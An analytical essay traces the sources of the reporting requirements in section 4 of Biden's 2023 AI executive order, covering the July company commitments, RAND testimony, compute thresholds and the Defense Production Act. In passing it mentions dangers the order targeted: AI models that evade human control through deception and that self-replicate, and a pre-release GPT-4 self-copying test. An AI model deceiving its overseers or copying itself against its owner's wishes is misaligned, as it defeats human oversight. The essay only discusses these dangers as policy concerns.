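The most famous warnings of 2023 are the hardest to connect with the text of the order. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to pause their largest experiments. Brookings quotes the letter's question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In May hundreds of well-known people signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

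The definition of a dual-use foundation model in Biden's order includes models that evade human control through deception. That example shares a theme with the pause letter but none of its wording, so it is only weak evidence that the letter influenced the drafting. The order did not pause any AI development, and the definition does not mention extinction.

On 8 March, before the pause letter came out, RAND's president told senators in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) that commercial firms, often outside the national security system, were driving the technology faster than government policy could follow. On 19 April, Matheny told another Senate panel that new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences kept him up at night. The order covers both dangers, and its compulsory reports gave officials a way to learn what commercial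 firms were doing. But many people in Washington shared these worries, so such general testimony is weak evidence of who shaped the order. At the year's best-known hearing, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing the most powerful models, but Biden did not create a licence.

AI had become a priority in the White House by early April. Diamond reported in CNN's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* that an aide showed Biden ChatGPT that month by having it turn a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. The meeting also covered cybersecurity and jobs. That spring, senior officials began meeting two or three times a week, led by the office of Jeff Zients, the new chief of staff. People who had advised the White House told Diamond they had feared it was neglecting AI after publishing the Blueprint.

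By late June officials were preparing executive orders but declined to give details. Diamond reported that their regular meetings covered misinformation, cybersecurity, economic change and equity. The article did not mention biological weapons.

The 4 May meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris, other officials and the heads of four AI companies has a clearer link to the order's text. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI in June, later told the Washington AI Network podcast (2024) that the White House had invited the executives to discuss the need for voluntary commitments. The White House also held a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity at the companies' request. Any influence the May meeting had on the order therefore came mainly through the commitments that followed.

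On 20 June Biden met critics and researchers in San Francisco, including Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, Jim Steyer of the children's media group Common Sense Media, and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League (Fortune, 2023). Two days later Harris told NPR (2023) that many people inside AI companies did not know how to manage even existing systems safely, and called for international regulation. Buolamwini was best known for research on racial and gender bias in facial recognition. Biden's visitors did not all bring him the same message, and nothing in section 4 can be traced to this meeting.

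### The July commitments

On 21 July seven leading companies agreed to eight commitments, which the White House published in full. The first was to red-team new models, both internally and with outside experts. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists five subjects that deserved "significant attention" in these tests. Four of them reappear, in the same sequence, in section 4.2 of the order, which lists the test results that companies had to report until NIST wrote its own guidance.

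| Subject of tests in the July commitments | Subject of compulsory reports in the order |
|---|---|
| Lowering barriers to developing, acquiring or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons | Lowering the barrier to developing, acquiring and using biological weapons, for non-state actors |
| Discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities | Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits |
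| Using tools, including to control physical systems | Using software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
| Making copies of itself | Self-replication or propagation |
| Bias and discrimination | Not listed |

Two groups worried about AI might independently have chosen weapons and hacking. They would be much less likely to both add tool use and self-replication and put all four in the same order. The match is very strong evidence that the drafters worked from the commitments, or that both lists came from the same earlier document.

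Officials' statements also support that claim. In July the White House called the commitments a first step towards "binding obligations", and Buchanan said in 2024 that the administration "built on" them in the order. The evidence that this list came from the work of 2023 is about as good as one can get for a White House text without seeing the drafts.

The drafters left the fifth subject, bias, out of the interim list of compulsory reports. They had started with the companies' promises, which covered testing for discrimination as well as for help with weapons, but kept only the dangers to security, which were closer to catastrophe. NIST's later guidance could still have covered bias, since the order's definition of red-teaming includes discriminatory outputs.

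The order also made the other commitments only partly mandatory. Companies had promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and the order required them to tell the government how they were doing so. They had promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, but the order required them to report only to the government. Section 4.2 has no equivalent to their promises to reward outsiders who find flaws and to publish each model's limitations. TheQ reports it required went to officials, not the public. The order assigned the work on labelling AI-generated content to the Commerce Department. Section 4 gave companies no duties matching the last two commitments, which were to research social harms and to use AI for problems such as cancer.

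The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. In the order, Biden replaced that comparison with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, well above the number used to train GPT-4. This also excluded the models already on sale.

It is less clear who first wrote the July list. According to Buchanan, the White House worked with the companies on the commitments, so either side could have proposed a given item. Before releasing GPT-4 that March, OpenAI had let outside researchers test whether it could copy itself, though no law required such a test. This suggests that the self-replication item came from the practice of AI companies and the safety researchers around them.

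On 12 September eight more companies joined the commitments, including IBM, Nvidia, Adobe and Palantir. The White House (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action", repeated that it was developing an executive order, and said it had consulted 20 other countries about the commitments. The announcement added no dangers to the July list, so it helps to date the drafting of the order but not to explain its content.

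### Alstott's six recommendations

A week later Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and former White House official, testified before a Senate subcommittee. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he warned that AI could eventually allow a single person to start a pandemic, and he recommended six measures. Five of them have some counterpart in section 4 of the order, though each counterpart is weaker than what he recommended.

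| Alstott's recommendation | Closest measure in section 4 |
|---|---|
| Require owners of very large computing clusters to report them, secure them and check who is using them for very large training runs | Owners had to report clusters; planned identity checks covered only foreign customers |
| Require developers to protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the same threshold had to tell the government about their protections |
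| Have independent experts assess these models, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones | Developers had to report the results of their own tests |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies and agencies can share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and machines to verify their customers | A framework to encourage screening by sellers, including of customers |
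| Require screening of synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, which researchers with federal funding would have to follow when buying |

Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that the order "captures all six", but that is true only in the loosest sense, because Biden left out the power to stop a release, probably the most consequential thing Alstott asked for. Alstott wanted a review like the one the Federal Aviation Administration gives rocket launches, with unsafe models held until their developers fixed the problems. Buchanan said of the order, "It doesn't limit what they can develop."

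The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the best evidence of a connection. Alstott described it as several times the size of any earlier training run. Someone who wanted a round number a little above GPT-4 could have chosen it independently, so the match is weaker evidence than a shared figure such as 3.7 × 10²⁵ would have been. It is still some evidence, because the number was used for the same purpose in both texts and Biden signed the order only 41 days after the hearing.

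Section 4.2 of the order departs from Alstott's testimony on computing clusters and biological models. Alstott suggested reports from clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips. The order set the threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of that year, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, so the threshold equals around 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure. The order also set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which Alstott did not propose in this testimony. That threshold, 10²³ training operations, is much lower than the one for other models.

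The White House announced in July that it was preparing an order, two months before Alstott testified, so he may have been repeating in public what RAND had already recommended in private. He noted that his testimony built on what Matheny had told Congress earlier. The hearing is therefore good evidence of what RAND's experts wanted by September 2023, but it does little to show that the testimony or the senators' questions changed the order's text.

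### What RAND supplied

In December 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's article *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*. Cruz relied on it in his letter to Matheny of 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz's summary, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (the post Alstott held) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had openly said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped draft it.

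RAND had described its part as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to a later statement reported by Fox News, Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These accounts don't flatly contradict each other, because a written recommendation can look a lot like a draft clause, and Matheny's colleagues could have done the work without him. The dispute is about how much RAND wrote and how much of that ended up in the order.

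Cruz is a partisan source. He was the senior Republican on the committee, and he presented AI safety rules as a plan to censor conservatives. He also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, when it was in fact a grant-making foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. But his central claim about RAND does not depend on his opinions, because a RAND spokesperson confirmed that it had contributed something.

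### The funding ties

The critics' case centres on Open Philanthropy's money. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for Matheny to spend as he saw fit, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). He put it into a technology policy training programme and a research fund. In October, Open Philanthropy gave another $10.5 million under its programme on risks from advanced AI, according to its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). The two gifts make up the $16 million that Cruz cited. Open Philanthropy has also recommended $14 million for RAND's biosecurity work.

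There were also personal ties. Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic. He also sat on the board of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which, with Open Philanthropy's support, places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. VentureBeat reported that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

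Two weeks before Biden signed the order, Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico report for Fortune. Politico had found that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics believed this network was drawing Washington's attention to speculative dangers, and perhaps pushing it towards rules that would favour the leading AI companies.

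These connections show that people worried about frontier risk had money and access, but they are much weaker evidence about who wrote the order. The October gift came too late to have paid for much of the drafting, and no public document connects a Horizon fellow to a particular clause. Section 4's reporting duty fell on developers of the largest models, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which weakens the claim that the section served them. The paperwork might later have hurt smaller rivals less able to afford it, but in 2023 a rival would have needed to train a model several times larger than GPT-4 before the general threshold applied.

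### Officials who were there before ChatGPT

Some of the people involved had already worked in the White House, which is a larger problem for the idea that outsiders brought frontier risk into it in 2023. Matheny held senior White House posts on technology and national security from March 2021 to June 2022 and became RAND's president in July 2022, according to the OECD's *Jason Matheny*. Alstott had worked at the National Security Council and OSTP before he joined RAND.

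Matheny also brought in Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used records released under the Freedom of Information Act to describe the arrangement. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university each month under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow experts. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding.

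Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously" followed every legal and ethical requirement, and that his only bosses were Biden and senior White House officials. He pointed out that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. The newspaper acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. Its documents are about Buchanan's hiring and do not show who drafted the order two years later.

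The people involved belonged to a small circle. The three witnesses at a September 2023 Senate hearing were Alstott, CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, and Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-136*, 2023). Allen had known Buchanan since about 2016 and interviewed him on stage in December 2024 (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024).

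In that interview Buchanan described the clearest example of frontier thinking before ChatGPT, the restrictions on selling China the chips used to train advanced AI. The administration imposed them on 7 October 2022, less than eight weeks before the chatbot's release. Buchanan said he and several colleagues had pressed for the restrictions because they thought computing power would be decisive for AI and national security. Before joining the government, he had argued in print that computing power mattered more than data. A year after the chip rules, Biden used computing power to decide which AI models and data centres American companies had to report.

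The chip controls kept hardware from a foreign rival and required nothing from American companies about the safety of their own models, so they were not an earlier version of those reports. Allen asked whether officials in 2022 had been thinking about the powerful general-purpose models that came later. Buchanan said that he could not speak for the others, but that he had long been convinced frontier AI mattered for national security. He said this two years after the event, when claiming foresight would have been flattering, but his published work supports at least the part about computing power.

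The State Department had acted too. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI told GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that a team at the department became interested in the risks of larger models about a year before ChatGPT, and commissioned an assessment a month before its release. Gladstone won the contract, so Harris had an interest in making the project sound farsighted. If his dates are right, at least one part of the government was spending money on the subject before the alarm of 2023. Commissioning a study is a much smaller step than making reports compulsory, so section 4's testing and reporting measures can still be classed as "frontier-driven". But a few officials shared the worry behind those measures before 2023, even if it was new to most of the White House.

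### What alarmed Biden

The president's worries seem to have differed from those of the security specialists. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, had spoken mainly of fake pictures and cloned voices, and Boak and O'Brien reported that this worry led Biden to prioritise labelling AI content. Buchanan remembered Biden saying at the signing that he had seen a convincing fake of himself, which Buchanan called "a catalyzing thing". Neither Reed nor Buchanan described Biden asking for reports on self-replicating models.

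Officials had begun preparing executive action before the *Mission: Impossible* film opened in July 2023, so the film can't have prompted that work. Reed's story about the film has nonetheless become a popular explanation of the order, though he said only that it gave Biden "plenty more to worry about".

Biden's alarm explains the order's pace better than its content. His Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his council of science advisers. On 26 October, four days before the signing, he reviewed the final text with his aides in a meeting that was planned for 30 minutes and lasted 70. A White House official told ABC News that Biden had been involved at every stage of the drafting. He also discussed AI over lunch in June with Barack Obama, who was consulting company leaders, campaigners and academics to help shape the administration's approach.

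Reed led the work that produced both the commitments and the order, according to Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI*. He had worked with that group, a children's media charity, from 2015 to 2020. Its chief executive was at the San Francisco meeting, and it later hired Reed to run its AI programme. These ties are as strong as RAND's, and neither set proves that the organisation wrote the order.

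### Advocates, alarmed officials or prepared people

Outside advocacy can explain some details of section 4. RAND says it made recommendations, its testimony contains the 10²⁶ threshold, and most of its proposals appear in the order in weaker form. Advocacy does not explain well why there was an order at all, since officials were already preparing one by June. The public campaigns had less success than the experts. The pause letter did not lead to a pause, while the less famous idea of requiring developers to report to the government became policy.

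Events explain the timing. In June, a member of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the government, told Diamond that their answer would have been very different six months earlier, and described a "wake-up call" among federal officials. Without ChatGPT, Zients's office would have had little reason to hold several meetings a week on AI. But being shaken by a fake video of himself would not alone have led the president to demand a report from every owner of a data centre capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, so someone had to propose that requirement.

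Kingdon's account of people with ready ideas finding an opening fits best. Buchanan had thought about computing power for years and was in the White House when the subject became urgent. Matheny and Alstott had recently left the White House, and knew both the officials and the kind of measure a president could order. The companies supplied a list of dangers they had already agreed to test for, which made it easier to require reports about them. On this account, it matters less whether a given sentence came from RAND or the White House, because people in both places had worked together and shared many concerns.

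The evidence for this explanation is moderate. By November 2022, these people are known to have had a conviction about computing power and a set of chip controls, but no known proposal to require safety reports from American developers. People who happened to be well prepared could have come up with the reports in spring 2023 and worked out the details in a hurry. A 2022 White House or CSET paper proposing such reports would greatly strengthen this explanation and weaken the claim that the reporting requirement began with the alarm of 2023.

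## Reports from developers of the largest models

Sections 4.2(a) and (b) of the order required some companies to tell the government about their AI models and data centres. These subsections are the order's clearest product of fear about frontier AI. Biden relied on a power Congress created in 1950, but no earlier president is known to have used it to ask companies how dangerous their AI was.

### What companies had to report

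The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports. The duty applied to any company "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model, so a company could have to report before it had a model to test. According to the White House text, it had to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- its current and planned training of such models, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
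- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and computer security around them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

Until NIST wrote its guidance for the tests, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on the four dangers carried over from the July commitments, such as help with biological weapons. This interim rule covered only tests "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had run none had no results to report. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes the order as requiring red-teaming, which is stronger than the interim wording.

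The order set a separate duty for owners of very large computing clusters, which are groups of machines linked to work on one task. Companies, individuals and other organisations had to report where such a cluster was and how much computing power it had, even if they rented out the machines and never trained a model.

Early accounts made the duty sound broader than it was. A White House spokesperson told MIT Technology Review that the mandate would apply to all future commercial AI models in the United States, according to *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. On the day of the signing, Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) reported that companies training foundation models would have to reveal their safety results, and its opening mentioned no size limit. Covington more accurately told its clients that the requirements might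 not affect most AI systems.

### The arithmetic of the thresholds

Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing the training will take, but can't be sure whether the model will be able to help someone make a weapon. Biden therefore used computing power to decide who had to report, until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions.

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold | A rough equivalent |
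|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | A trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training | 100 Nvidia H100 chips running for a month |
| Computing clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 H100 chips |

The first equivalent comes from a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

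A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much calculation, or four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

The rule works well for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Morrison Foerster cites 3.14 × 10²³, about 1/318 of the order's threshold.

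A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) tokens, or about 17 trillion. A model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, would need about 41 trillion tokens.

A cluster at the reporting threshold could train a model at the reporting threshold within weeks. At 10²⁰ operations per second, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of full speed, the job would take about 29 days. A cluster half that size could do the same work in about two months. Its owner wouldn't have had to report the cluster, but the company training the model would still have had to report the model.

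The count of 100,000 chips depends on how one measures their speed. Morrison Foerster cites Nvidia's figure of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which would halve the count. But that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. Commerce later specified that owners should measure speed without sparsity.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. A hundred H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach it in 29 days, so some universities could do it. The order doesn't explain the difference. Presumably its drafters thought a model trained on genes or proteins could help someone design a pathogen with much less training computation than a chatbot would need.

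Such a model fits the definition of a dual-use foundation model badly, because the definition calls for broad training data and uses "across a wide range of contexts". Morrison Foerster noticed a related gap between the thresholds, which apply to "any model" above a certain size, and the reports, which concern only dual-use foundation models. The firm suggested that the drafters assumed every model above a threshold would meet the definition. That assumption is plausible for a successor to GPT-4 but less so for a specialised protein model.

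### Which models crossed the line

No general model known to the public crossed the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023. According to a Time report that Morrison Foerster cites, a Biden official said at a briefing that the government had set the threshold to exclude current models but probably include the next generation.

Epoch AI gives the following figures. It rates the first, second and fifth as low-precision or speculative.

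| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38% |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150% |

Grok-3 was the first model estimated to exceed the order's reporting threshold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Grok-3 came out the month after Trump revoked the order. Companies could still have had something to report before then, because the duty covered planned training as well as finished models.

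At least one biological model already exceeded the lower threshold for such models. In July 2023 a Chinese team described xTrimoPGLM, a protein model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 6 × 10²³ operations. Commerce would have had difficulty making a developer in China report.

Nobody outside the companies knows how many models have crossed the general threshold since mid-2025. Epoch projected in May 2025 that about 30 would have crossed it by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that the New York Times put the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ operations. But on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used less than 10²⁶. He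 credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure of less than 10²⁶ included the later stages of training as well as the first.

If the order were still in force with its original threshold, some of the most capable models of 2026 would therefore not be covered. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ for federal rules since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that this could raise costs for smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

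The order's drafters had allowed for some of this by telling Commerce to update the conditions regularly. Morrison Foerster pointed out another weakness in 2023 when it predicted that some developers would build models just below the threshold, much as Nvidia had designed chips just below the limits on exports to China.

### Where the idea of a compute threshold came from

Researchers were treating computing power as a rough guide to what AI could do long before ChatGPT. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, calculated in *AI and Compute* that the computing used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months since 2012. In 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as its developers used more computing power, data and parameters. Their paper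 also popularised the rule of six operations per parameter per token. (The second author is the McCandlish who, six years later, argued that compute had become a poor guide to progress.)

The US government had also used a computing threshold, though for hardware. Its October 2022 controls on exports to China covered chips above a certain performance and defined a supercomputer partly by its theoretical maximum speed. The order uses the same kind of measure for clusters. Classifying machines by speed therefore predates the alarm of 2023, although the chip controls placed no requirements on American developers.

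Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, who included staff of leading AI companies, published the much-discussed paper *Frontier AI Regulation* in July 2023. It suggested that governments could treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10²⁶ operations, as potentially dangerous.

The paper came out more than two months before Jeff Alstott of RAND gave senators the same number. By September the figure was already circulating among people who worked on frontier risk, so its appearance in the order doesn't show that RAND was the source, but it does strengthen the link between the order and that wider group. No known proposal from before ChatGPT paired this number with a duty on American developers.

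The level of the threshold mattered as much as the idea of having one. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold for models posing "systemic risks" at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's. That lower threshold would have covered both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

### A law from the Korean War

President Harry Truman signed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that industry could supply the armed forces in Korea. Congress has renewed it 53 times, by Morrison Foerster's count, and has repeatedly widened its definition of "national defense". The definition now includes military and energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure.

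Most of the Act's famous uses concerned supplies. Mehra (2025) lists many of them in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Gerald Ford used the Act to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Jimmy Carter to fund research into synthetic fuels, and Trump to get ventilators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. Biden used it in 2022 to direct ingredients to makers of baby formula.

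Biden needed section 705, a less famous part of the Act, to require the AI reports. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The order did not cite the section by number, but *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) identified it from the order's wording and from what Commerce officials said afterwards. A 2012 executive order had already delegated the power to Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises it.

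BIS normally uses section 705 for surveys of industries that matter to defence. In 2018, for example, it studied the suppliers of the Air Force's C-17 transport plane. Another assessment, finished in February 2022, covered supply chains for communications and information technology.

The Commerce Department had surveyed the AI industry before. For its *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994), officials questioned companies and universities about research, sales and foreign competition. They estimated the world market at $900 million and worried that the United States had fallen behind Japan in fuzzy logic, a method for handling imprecise information that manufacturers used in washing machines and camcorders. They were most concerned that the country would lose its lead because of cuts in military research budgets.

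This assessment is a precedent for the government questioning AI companies, but a poor one for the order's questions, because nobody in 1994 asked whether the software could evade its operators. It is also uncertain as a legal precedent. Bullock and colleagues mention it when discussing section 705, but it cites two defence authorisation acts as its basis and does not name the Defense Production Act.

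Lawyers had also thought about applying the Act to modern AI before ChatGPT. CSET's 2021 paper *A DPA for the 21st Century* has a chapter on using the Act's information and other powers to "Build and Secure the National Security Innovation Base". Bullock and colleagues cite its suggestions that the government could claim priority access to cloud computing in a crisis, or subsidise equipment for making chips. These ideas concern securing a supply of AI. They show that the legal tool was available and that people in Washington knew of it, which made it easier to use in 2023.

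Biden's use was unusual in two ways. Past surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, as Bullock and colleagues point out, while the order called for information indefinitely. The country was also at peace. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he complained that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American business owners and workers. His remark has no legal force, and BIS has conducted many peacetime surveys since.

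### Was it legal?

Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies likely to have to report. None is known to have sued. The loudest objections came from Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists. Officials of 20 states sent the government a critical comment in February 2024.

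Some critics argued that the Act is meant to support production, not restrict it. Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product, and that BIS had looked at security before. Its C-17 study devoted more than ten pages to manufacturers' spending on physical and computer security. Their reply is convincing, but a simpler one is that Section 4.2(a) did not restrict production, since a company that filed its report could still train and sell its model.

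Another objection was that AI was not a national emergency, but Section 705 doesn't require one. It allows the president to collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act.

Mehra makes a more careful case, accepting that the president has wide discretion under section 705 but arguing that he can use it only to carry out the Act's own purpose of securing goods and services for national defence. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, which concerned a procurement order by President Bill Clinton, a federal appeals court looked for a clear "nexus" between a presidential order and the purpose of the statute behind it. Mehra finds no such link in Biden's order, whose aims included reducing bias and labelling AI content, and which addressed largely speculative dangers.

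Part of this argument relies on the wrong passages. Mehra's quotations about labelling, discrimination and job losses come from the order's opening sections, which introduce the whole document. Section 4.2(a) has its own stated purpose, to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence and critical infrastructure. Its interim list of tests does not include bias.

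The point about speculation is harder to dismiss. Nobody in 2023 had shown that a model could copy itself across the internet against its owner's wishes. But section 705 is a power to ask questions, and governments often ask them because they don't know how serious a danger is. Mehra also thinks Trump could lawfully order AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if he presented the order as a defence against foreign adversaries. In his view, Trump could even make developers evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, which is a heavier burden than filing a report. On that view, the problem with Biden's order was more with its justification than with the law it relied on.

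Finally, Mehra suggests that the reporting duty might trigger the major questions doctrine, under which courts hesitate to find a power of great economic or political significance in vague statutory language. Mehra also notes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agencies' regulations. The government's estimate of the work involved counts against the duty having great economic significance. BIS expected all new respondents together to spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If there were 15 of them, each would spend about 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time.

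A single survey of AI developers would probably have survived a legal challenge. The requirement to report indefinitely was more vulnerable. Even Bullock and colleagues, who found the main objections weak, acknowledged that it raised "potentially troubling issues" of executive overreach. No court is known to have ruled on the matter.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

Commerce met its deadline on 26 January 2024, when BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. That day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at the Hoover Institution that companies would have to share their safety data "every time they train a new large language model". Three days later, the department announced on social media that the requirement was in effect.

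The public learned almost nothing else. Section 705 keeps companies' answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. In July 2024 Bullock and colleagues found no published details of the requirement beyond the order itself.

BIS proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. Suppose a company planned in spring 2025 to start a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations that August. It would have had to follow these steps:

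1. By 15 April, it would email BIS to say that it planned such a run within six months.
2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. It would email BIS again every quarter. Once it had nothing further to report, it would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

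The proposal kept the order's computing thresholds for general models and clusters. It raised the minimum speed of the network linking a cluster's machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters with slower networks. It also dropped the condition that the machines had to be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked sites. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

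BIS also proposed to ask for "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security. It listed this among the items the order required, but section 4.2(a) contains no such item. A company worried about open-ended questions would have had good reason to object.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them wealthy technology firms. The range was wide partly because the thresholds were above "all or virtually all" models in use. The reporting duty could in principle have applied to other organisations too, since the proposal's definition of "company" included universities and research centres.

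The public comment period closed on 11 October. Omaar (2024), writing on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the rule's reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

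Trump revoked the order two months later, and no final rule is known to have followed. The Defense Production Act and Commerce's delegated power did not depend on Biden's order, so the new administration could have continued the reports. In 2026 it instead chose a voluntary approach to frontier models and disclaimed any authority to license them, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

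The most unusual part of Biden's plan, regular reports with no end date, therefore never became a permanent regulation. Commerce certainly did carry out a compulsory survey, as it had done under section 705 for decades.

### An old power and a new duty

Commerce's explanation of the rule is the best argument against calling the reports frontier-driven. BIS began with the needs of the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and satellites were adopting AI, so the government had to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable. It turned to enemies and terrorists using AI to develop weapons only after several paragraphs on that subject. Read alone, the explanation makes the reports look like an ordinary survey of a new industry.

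But BIS had to describe the reports in a way that fitted the statute, and it was writing almost a year after Biden had chosen the questions. The questions are better evidence than that description. According to the same notice, most BIS surveys ask about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research. The order's questions are not directly about any of these, apart from the development of the models. They are about whether a model makes biological weapons easier to obtain, finds flaws in software or copies itself. An official who only wanted to know whether the Air Force could buy good AI would have had little use for the answer about copying.

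There is strong evidence that the reports from developers were a frontier-driven provision, as they pass every test for one. The Defense Production Act permitted the government to ask for the reports, but no law required them. No federal version is known from before 30 November 2022, and the closest candidates, the industrial surveys and the chip controls, had other purposes. The list of dangers came from promises that companies made in July 2023, and the 10²⁶ figure appeared in a paper about frontier risk the same month.

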